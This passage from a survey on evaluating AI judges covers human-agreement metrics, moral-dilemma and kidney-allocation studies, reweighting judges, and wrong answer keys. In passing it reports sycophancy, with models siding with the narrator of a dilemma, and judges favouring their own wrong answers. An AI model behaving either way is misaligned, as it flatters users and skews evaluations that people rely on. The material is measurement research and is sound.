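A score above 1 does not prove that a judge is better than people, either. On the item that people scored 4, 4, 3, a judge that answers 4 is closer to them on average than they are to one another. A judge can therefore exceed 1 by scoring near the middle of the panel's range, without detecting anything the panel missed. Several judges did exceed 1 on readability, where agreement among people was barely distinguishable from random scoring. He and colleagues recommend reporting HCA alongside the results for each consensus group and keeping human review for contested items.

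### Tests that keep the disagreement in

Another approach is to test whether a panel's agreement falls when the judge joins it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the judge passes if one can be confident that disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than 10%. An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares the judge with each person in turn, but requires the same people to have rated every item.

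Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-collection pairings, or in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. Because the test does not sort items by disagreement, it avoids the selection effect. But it averages results over the whole collection, so a judge can pass by doing well on the clear items. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, which would rule out testing the low-consensus summaries separately.

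For those items, changing what the raters report may help more. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, describes letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. Five people might split three to two on a commit message because each finds both verdicts acceptable, or because two groups firmly disagree. Forced choices produce the same split in both cases. In the first case, either verdict from the judge is fine, but in the second, one group will disagree with the judge whichever verdict it gives.

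## Moral dilemmas and kidney allocation: agreement where people agree

Clearer instructions might help raters agree more closely about a commit message, but they are less likely to settle whether someone with two children ought to pay for a brother's graduate school. People can agree on the facts of such a case, and even on which considerations matter, and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh those considerations differently. An AI judge that shares our view of each consideration may also weigh them differently from us, and easy cases will rarely reveal the difference.

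### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To make it harder for the models to repeat memorized verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story and kept only the 7% of stories that it never identified as coming from the forum. They had 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", 32 per dilemma, and asked each of ten models for 32 verdicts per dilemma as well.

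For each dilemma, they measured the difference between two shares:

Δ = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|.

Δ is the difference between the share of people and the share of a model's answers that say "acceptable", so 60% and 90% give a Δ of 0.30. Averaged over all dilemmas, Δ was 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and 0.29 to 0.34 for the other seven. A "council" that mixed the answers of different models had a Δ of 0.22. The models came close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, Δ rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

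### How much of the decline comes from the measure

Some of this decline would occur regardless of what the models understood. If a share c of people hold the majority view, a model that always sides with the majority has a Δ of 1 − c. It will look almost perfect when 95% of people agree and poor when 55% do. The table compares this model with one that gives each verdict exactly half the time, and with a second group of 32 people whose views differ from the first group's only by chance.

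| Consensus level | Always sides with the majority | Splits its answers evenly | Second group of 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The five groups of dilemmas are equal in size, so the averages are comparable with those of the real models. We can learn very little from an average of 0.25, since a model can get it by always following the majority or by ignoring the dilemma. The decline alone isn't informative either, because a model that always followed the majority would show a steeper one than the real models did. Near an even split, that model would be 0.45 away from people, while the real models were 0.34 away or less.

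Near an even split, the second group of people would differ from the first by about 0.10. The models' Δ there was 0.34, so their answers were much more one-sided than people's. A model would get about that Δ if it gave the same verdict every time on two-thirds of these dilemmas and split roughly as people do on the rest. The OpenAI models also did no better than the majority follower on the other four groups of dilemmas. If their overall average was 0.24, their average on those groups was about 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the follower. They must sometimes have sided with the minority, or varied their answers where people hardly did.

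In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) add that the models usually defaulted to "acceptable" when opinion was almost evenly split. The two versions differ on which verdict made up 63% of the forum's comments, so it is unclear whether the models were following the forum's majority verdict.

An evaluator can also miss a model's leniency if people side with the narrator in every easy case. On the original posts, before the rewriting, the divergence between the models' verdicts and people's (zero when they match) was 0.12 when more than 90% of people sided with the narrator, but over 0.35 when more than 90% thought the narrator was wrong. Russo and colleagues attribute this difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is talking to them. After the rewriting, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

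### The same values in different proportions

Each verdict came with a short explanation. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in these explanations and grouped them into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

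We would expect some of this difference, because 32 people phrase things in more varied ways than one model asked 32 times. The values a model mentions may also not be what determines its verdict. To test whether emphasis affects verdicts, the researchers gave the models a different set of weighted values for each answer, drawn at random from the values people tend to mention on that topic. The average Δ fell from 0.22 to 0.08, about what we would expect from a second group of people. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

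More varied prompts would by themselves make the answers more varied, which reduces Δ near an even split. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because sampling from six broad moral categories instead of the 60 values brought no improvement. The reported Δ near an even split fell to 0.05, which looks too low, because with 32 independent answers, chance alone should produce about 0.07 even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Perhaps the 0.05 comes from comparing averages over the whole group of dilemmas.

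### Six models that agree until considerations conflict

Forum posts differ in too many ways to show which consideration decided a verdict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler cases. In each case, two patients need the only available kidney, and the prompt gives only their ages, how many drinks a day they had before their diagnosis, and how many children depend on them. An earlier study had put the same 14 pairs of patients to people. The patients differed in one attribute in nine pairs and in at least two in the other five. Each of nine models judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

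Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Most people also preferred the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with most people when the patients differed only in dependents, but not when they also differed in age or drinking.

In the detailed results, six of the nine models made the same choices on all nine single-attribute pairs, always favoring the younger patient, the lighter drinker or the one with more dependents. They also agreed on three of the other five pairs, including one in which the attributes did not conflict. The table shows how often each model chose the patient with more dependents in the remaining two pairs.

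| Model | Aged 32 with two dependents, against aged 18 with none | Two dependents and two drinks a day, against one of each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more weight to dependents than to either a 14-year age difference or an extra daily drink, and Llama gave them less weight than either. The other four models ranked dependents above the drink but, at least most of the time, below the age difference. An evaluator who tested only the nine simple pairs would have concluded that the six models were interchangeable.

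Two pairs are little evidence for ranking anyone's priorities, and the models' choices about dependents sometimes changed with the order of the questions. When Dickerson and colleagues shuffled the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43% of the pairs, while GPT-4o did so in only 7%.

The models' answers also varied far less than those of a group of people. Dickerson and colleagues report that people chose against the majority 17% of the time and the models only 0.2 to 6% of the time. For seven of the eight models listed, however, the detailed results show that "the majority" was the model's own most common answer, not people's, so the low figures show that a model rarely departed from its own most common answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 6% of the time, but it disagreed with most people far more often on pairs that differed only in dependents.

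### Opposite priorities and 86% agreement

In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues compared the models with 289 people on eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The people and models all ranked the same two patients at the top and the same two at the bottom. Among the other four, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while several models did the reverse.

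Some models followed nearly rigid rules. DeepSeek-R1 chose the younger patient almost regardless of drinking or health, while Llama chose the lighter drinker almost regardless of age or health. People were more flexible. They generally favored the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. Any judge that favors youth, light drinking and good health will choose the better patient in all 19. Suppose one judge strictly ranks age first, then drinking, then health, while another ranks drinking first, then age, then health. They will agree on 24 of the 28 pairs, or 86%, and disagree on the four where age favors one patient and drinking favors the other.

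A judge's priorities, like its strictness, can depend on how the evaluator asks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking above age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when they saw each question on its own.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested scenarios with more attributes, including some that an earlier team had designed to divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. In several divisive scenarios, most models chose the patient that the majority of people had rejected. They often did not let family ties or drinking outweigh a patient's criminal record. They also gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. Disagreeing with a narrow majority proves little when the scenarios were chosen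 because they divide people. But most of the models leaned the same way, which independent random errors would not explain.

### Why simple cases don't reveal the weights

A small calculation shows how two judges can match on every simple case and disagree on conflicts. Suppose a judge considers only age and dependents, and chooses patient A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂))).

Here d₁ is 1 if age favors A, −1 if it favors B and 0 if the patients are the same age, and d₂ does the same for dependents. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much age and dependents matter to the judge. An age-first judge has weights of 6 and 4, and a family-first judge has weights of 4 and 6.

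| Case | Age-first judge chooses the expected patient | Family-first judge chooses the expected patient | Likelihood ratio for age-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only age differs (younger expected) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.016 |
| Only dependents differ (more expected) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 0.984 |
| Younger patient against one with more dependents | 88% choose the younger | 12% choose the younger | 7.4 |

The two ratios for simple cases multiply to exactly 1, so expected answers on 100 age cases and 100 dependents cases provide no evidence about which consideration a judge puts first. If the judge chooses the younger patient in a single case where the two considerations conflict, that choice favors the hypothesis that it puts age first by 7.4 to 1.

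The six models in the kidney study gave the same answer to most simple pairs all 60 times, so we can tell which way each preference runs but almost nothing about how strong it is. We could learn more from simple pairs if the judge were less decisive. If it chose the younger patient 95% of the time and the one with more dependents 70% of the time, we could infer that age mattered more to it. For these six models, we have to compare the strength of preferences mainly through pairs where they conflict, just as we use divided votes to place a Supreme Court justice on an ideological scale.

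### Learning the weights from human decisions

If the weights are the problem, examples of how people resolve conflicts should help. Dickerson and colleagues had choices from 132 people, who each judged 40 random pairs of patients. They fine-tuned four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. The models' accuracy on these rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. The models became more likely to favor lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, as people did.

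That is a substantial improvement for 3,960 examples, but a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. When people disagree with one another, a method that gives everyone the same answer can't do much better. A small neural network that learned about each person separately, from 20 of their choices, predicted their other 20 with 82% accuracy, so people's priorities are stable enough to learn from fairly few decisions. Eight language models given the same 20 choices in their prompts were right 51 to 64% of the time, about the same as without the examples.

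Fine-tuning was less successful at teaching the models when to hesitate. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues offered people and models the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models almost never did. They also tried replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

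After fine-tuning on data that included coin flips, the models started to choose that option, but usually in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. An evaluator who looked only at how often a judge expressed doubt might think fine-tuning had solved the problem, but a judge that is supposed to pass contested cases to a human needs to express doubt about the right cases.

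### Judges that see the same qualities and pick different winners

The moral dilemma and kidney studies tested models from 2024 and 2025. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the 2026 models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a more typical task for AI judges, choosing the better of two answers to a question. The paper distinguishes a judge's perception of the answers, such as which is clearer or more detailed, from its prioritization, or how much each quality counts toward its overall verdict.

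The study used 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as humor, rigor and factual accuracy. Judges made each attribute comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the main analysis counts only comparisons that gave the same result both times. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had made consistently. This average covers 19 judges and leaves out two small models because they mostly chose whichever answer came second.

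One question asked for the best home workout routine. The first answer said it depends on the person and suggested seeing a doctor and a trainer, while the second listed exercises. All 19 judges found the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the cautious answer more insightful. Overall, 11 judges preferred the list and 8 preferred the cautious answer.

Seven people rated 23 pairs, 21 of them chosen because the AI judges disagreed. The majority of people and the majority of AI judges matched on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, and the people were tied on the other. On overall verdicts, the two majorities matched in only 13 of the 22 cases where people had a majority. On a question about choosing a stand mixer, the people all agreed on all three attributes but split evenly on which answer was better.

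The study's design exaggerates the contrast between 54 of 55 and 13 of 22. In many of these cases the AI judges had split 10 to 11, so their majority could have gone either way, and a match rate near one half was likely. The researchers also picked two or three attributes per case to make the differences between the answers easy to see. Across the full collection, judges agreed more on attributes than on overall verdicts only when inconsistent comparisons were discarded. With a single reading of each attribute, pairs of judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall verdicts.

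Judges also agreed less about some of the attributes that matter most. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66%. So some disagreements that look like differences in priorities are probably about which answer is right. In one case, a user asks to be reminded in 30 minutes to pick up milk. One answer explains that a language model can't keep track of time and offers help with setting an alarm, while the other promises to remind the user. The judges split 10 to 11 and the people 3 to 4. If the model can't send reminders, the promise is false, and the case may be difficult rather than contested.

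The weights that Cao and colleagues estimated for each judge are better evidence for differences in priorities. They used the same kind of formula as in the kidney example, with 87 attributes instead of two. A judge's weights were very similar when estimated separately from two halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. This fell slightly, to 0.58, when every judge's weights were estimated from the same attribute judgments, so differences in perception can't explain the low correlation. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

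### Steering a judge by changing its weights

Cao and colleagues then replaced each judge's own weights with ones fitted to a dataset's reference labels. The judge still compared the two answers on each attribute, but the fitted weights were used to combine these comparisons into a verdict. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. A good part of the gain came from one dataset in which the plainer answer was always correct, so the weights only had to penalize length and formatting. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points instead of 5.5.

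The method needs few labels. With 256 per dataset, it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels for all four judges compared. When both methods used all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains leveled off after 128 to 256 labels.

Reweighting can also make a judge worse. On JudgeBench, which includes many pairs where one answer is objectively correct, average agreement fell by 2.4 points, and Kimi K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. This is probably because Kimi K3 was good at identifying the correct answer, and a weighted sum of attributes is a poor substitute for that. Several weak judges improved on the same items. Reweighting therefore seems best suited to cases where a judge interprets the answers correctly but weights their attributes differently from the people who use it.

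### Should a judge match a divided public?

Russo et al. and Dickerson et al. both treat the spread of human answers as something a model should reproduce, which may be the wrong standard for a judge. If 55% of people find an action acceptable, a judge that matched them would approve it 55% of the time and condemn it 45% of the time, giving opposite verdicts on identical cases. It would also agree with a randomly chosen person only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% for a judge that always sided with the majority. A thoughtful person who answered the same dilemma 32 times would probably give the same verdict each time, and so would score worse on Δ than the models did on dilemmas where people split almost evenly.

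Dickerson and colleagues reply that one deployed model may decide a great many cases, so the distribution of its answers matters. Ten doctors with different priorities would give kidneys to different kinds of patient, but a single model with a rigid rule would always favor the same kind, and people who reject its priorities would never get their way. One could answer that similar patients deserve the same treatment, or that a lottery is fairer when their claims are nearly equal. People disagree about which approach is fairest, and measuring how closely a model matches the public can't settle that.

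The case for reflecting disagreement is stronger when a model gives advice, because someone facing a dilemma may want to know that others are divided. Russo and colleagues tested answers that combined several moral perspectives in one explanation. The 100 participants rated these answers better than ordinary ones at reflecting multiple viewpoints, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. But they preferred them in only 51.6% of 500 comparisons, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

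A hospital that wants a single firm verdict might reasonably give more weight to either age or drinking. Either way, it would have to test the judge on patients for whom the two conflict, and compare the verdicts with its own policy rather than with public opinion, which is split.

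## Questions the judge cannot answer, and answer keys that are wrong

No expert can settle for everyone which patient should get a kidney. Most questions about accounting, mathematics or physics have a right answer, but an AI judge may not know it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can recognize right answers to questions they could not answer themselves.

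### Marking answers the judge could not have given

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers for the study, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease, paid in three installments, affects a business's accounts for the first nine months. The expense is $7,875, although the business had paid only $3,000 by then. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

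Five of the models also served as judges. In one task, they saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human verdicts, broken down by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself and whether it was given a human-written reference answer.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Could not answer, with reference |
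|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o failed about 30% of the 200 questions, and its kappa on those was 0.30. An evaluator who validated it only on the questions it could answer would have measured a kappa of 0.78, with no sign of the lower figure.

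Missing knowledge is probably the main cause of the gap, because a correct reference answer closed most of it. Questions that a judge can't answer may also be harder to mark for other reasons. Self-preference may have contributed too, since the wrong answers to a question the judge had failed included its own, and judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had failed, its kappa fell to 0.16.

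A good reference answer could matter more than a better judge. When judging the same responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could outperform GPT-4o without one, even though Qwen had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

The reference has to be right, though. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Having an expert check a model's answer is therefore nearly as good as having the expert write one. Skipping the check is risky, because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

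A legal exam gives a weaker hint of the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test for members of a Polish appeal board, whose examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

### Do newer judges have the same weakness?

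The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and models have since become much better at answering questions. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They didn't check which questions each judge could answer, but they compared MT-Bench, whose labels record people's preferences, with JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

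| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Three generations of OpenAI models are practically tied on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench kappa doubles from the oldest to the newest. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. So a judge's own ability still matters a great deal when there is a right answer, and a preference benchmark can hide this almost completely.

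These results may understate what current judges can do, because the researchers switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in many of the models. The results also don't show whether a judge like Claude Opus 4.6, which makes few errors, makes them mostly on questions it can't answer. If so, stronger judges will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be on the questions that are hardest to label reliably.

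The paper's best-known result is that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. As we saw earlier, a good part of that gap comes from how the two figures treat ties. The average gap was only about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, another collection of paired answers. These gaps have a simple explanation. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one half, so

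κ = 2p_o − 1,

and the gap between p_o and κ is 1 − p_o, which is just the judge's error rate. The average error rates were 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, so the gap there mostly restates how often the judges were wrong.

Some researchers report 2p_o − 1, called PABAK, even when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does so because kappa can drop sharply on such samples despite high raw agreement. But PABAK can be high even when the judge is poor. It would give 0.80 to the judge in our first example that missed every unsafe chatbot reply.

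The study also found judges that were highly repeatable but clearly biased. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench pairs again, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge. Yet the share of its verdicts that went to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. On JudgeBench it was almost as repeatable (0.979), but it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern.

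### Why a judge can't replace most human labels

Evaluators can estimate how often a new model answers correctly by having a judge mark thousands of answers, having people label a small sample, and using the sample to correct the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

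Let s be 1 if an answer is really correct and 0 if it isn't, and let s̃ be the judge's mark. A simple corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

(average of s̃ over many unlabeled answers) + (average of s − s̃ over n labeled answers).

The second term removes the judge's bias. The first term can be made as precise as we like, since the judge's marks are cheap, but the second depends on n. If we give the judge's marks the best possible weight, n human labels become worth at most

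n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. Using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method does better, as long as it treats the judge as a black box.

We still have to show that ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge's mistakes are the wrong answers it accepts plus the correct answers it rejects. The model's mistakes are all the wrong answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it rejects at least as many correct answers as wrong ones, and at least half of the answers it rejects are correct.

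For example, suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 556 human labels give the same precision as 1,000 without the judge. If the judge instead rejects ten answers, five of them wrongly, ρ² is 0.20 and we need 802 labels. In general, the largest possible saving factor under the theorem's conditions is twice the model's accuracy (here 1.8), so it approaches 2 only when the model is almost always right.

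High agreement doesn't guarantee even this much. In our first example, the two raters who labeled replies at random agreed on 90.5% of them, but ρ between their labels was zero, so one rater would save the other no work.

In practice, the savings were often much smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several models on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. In earlier studies, the gain in effective sample size had rarely exceeded 50%.

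Without correction, a judge can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them are right whenever the judge is. A better model's extra correct answers are then all on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those answers wrong, which lowers the model's score.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when a judge can run a program to see whether it works. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by up to a factor of four. Evaluators can also make assumptions about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate and allows them to differ between parts of the test set. Evaluators who reliably know these rates from another source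 could in principle beat the theorem's limit, because the theorem doesn't assume such knowledge. But if the rates come from easy cases, they may be badly wrong for hard ones.

### Finding wrong answers in the key

All this assumes that the human labels are correct. As shown earlier, wrong labels on 2% of easy items can remove most of the evidence those items provide about a judge. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the same kind of mathematics to find wrong labels. They assume that more capable models should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often.

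The study uses answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges (JudgeBench, RM-Bench and two versions of RewardBench), and the other three contain multiple-choice questions in science and math. Removing items on which the models were tied or unanimous left 19,164.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from the items on which abler models generally did better. They then fitted the four-parameter curve to every item, using the ceiling d that we met in the worked example. They did this once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1, the chance of matching the key rises toward certainty as ability increases. With d = 0, the formula becomes

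P = c − c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

so the chance falls from c for the weakest models to zero for the strongest. The score for each item is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the models' actual responses. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, and the item is flagged.

This flagged 874 items, 596 of them from RM-Bench. To estimate how many of the keys were wrong, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the arguments of models on both sides. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% of the keys were wrong, excluding items that were a matter of taste. Of all the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

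GPT-5.4 might share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the models could still all share some errors. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes judged the answer key correct when neither answer was clearly better.

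One JudgeBench question is how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path before it hits the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 meters. When another benchmark turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with ten options, its answer key listed 198.7 meters, and JudgeBench inherited the error. Judges have to choose between a response that gives 198.7 meters and one that gives 202.7. Both are wrong, so a judge that solves the problem correctly has no right answer to pick.

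RM-Bench tests whether judges value substance over style. Its hardest items pair a short correct answer with a long, nicely formatted one that contains an error, but some of the short answers are too short to be useful. In one item, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer marked as better just restates the task in one sentence, while the one marked as worse contains a working program. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items it could fit. A judge that failed many of the flagged items might have been choosing the better answers.

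The items on which all the models agreed were still useful for checking the key, though Land and Bikel had left them out of the fit. They inspected the 27 items on which every generative model had rejected the key, and classified 22 as mislabeled and 5 as a matter of taste.

Agreement with a wrong key can also be a warning about the judge. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained specifically to score answers, matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have counted those matches in the model's favor.

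The method can also flag a correct key. Six of the 165 fitted items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions checked by experts, had positive scores. Land and Bikel treated these keys as correct and suggest that weaker models were guessing while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of responses, so a flag justifies asking an expert but not changing the label.

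### When the experts' solutions were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by experts. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The models in this study solve problems rather than judge answers, but an answer key for a judge would have to come from the same kind of expert.

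GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. An evaluator using the original key would have underestimated the best model and could not have noticed from the score alone.

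These disagreements were easier to resolve because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. Two independent calculations rarely arrive at the same wrong decimal, whereas wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. If a reworked solution matches the model's number, both are very probably right, unless they rely on the same faulty formula.

Other disagreements came from errors by the models. Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. An expert can identify mistakes like these by comparing the solution with the question.

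A few of the questions were flawed. Two did not specify a convention, so Chandra and colleagues accepted answers under each convention the models had used. No model solved the one problem Astra missed, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The team admits that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". They kept the problem because researchers also have to work with imprecise data, but failing it is weaker evidence of a lack of ability than failing a clearly stated problem.

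### Is the judge wrong, or the label?

A disagreement on a difficult item can therefore mean that the judge is wrong, that the label is wrong or that the question is faulty. If we set faulty questions aside for a moment, we can calculate which of the first two is more likely. Suppose an item has two possible verdicts, the judge is right with probability P, and a share w of labels is wrong, independently of the judge's mistakes. The judge and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that it is the label is

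wP / (wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)).

This is more than one half whenever w > 1 − P, which means the labels are wrong more often than the judge. The first three rows of the table use the judges and items from the worked example, and the last row adds a much better judge.

| Item and judge | Judge is right | Labels wrong | Chance that the label is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item, strong judge | 99.7% | 2% | 86% |
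| Easy item, weak judge | 97.6% | 2% | 46% |
| Difficult item, strong judge | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Difficult item, much better judge | 98% | 10% | 84% |

When a strong judge disagrees with a label, we should suspect the label if the case is easy and usually suspect the judge if it is hard, even though labels on hard cases are wrong five times as often in this example. The last row resembles *TheoPhysEval*, where the best model made fewer mistakes than the answer key.

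We rarely know P for hard items, and estimating it from easy ones would assume what we are trying to find out. But some checks don't require knowing P. An evaluator can swap the order of the two answers, and if the verdict changes, it isn't good evidence against the label. The evaluator can also ask the judge to solve the problem before it sees either answer. An expert can often check that solution faster than they could write a new one. If it is wrong, the judge probably didn't understand the answers it was marking.

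Comparing judges of different ability also helps distinguish hard items from wrong labels. If the weaker judges reject the label and the stronger ones accept it, the item is probably just difficult. If the stronger ones reject it, someone should recheck the key, though strong judges can make the same mistake.

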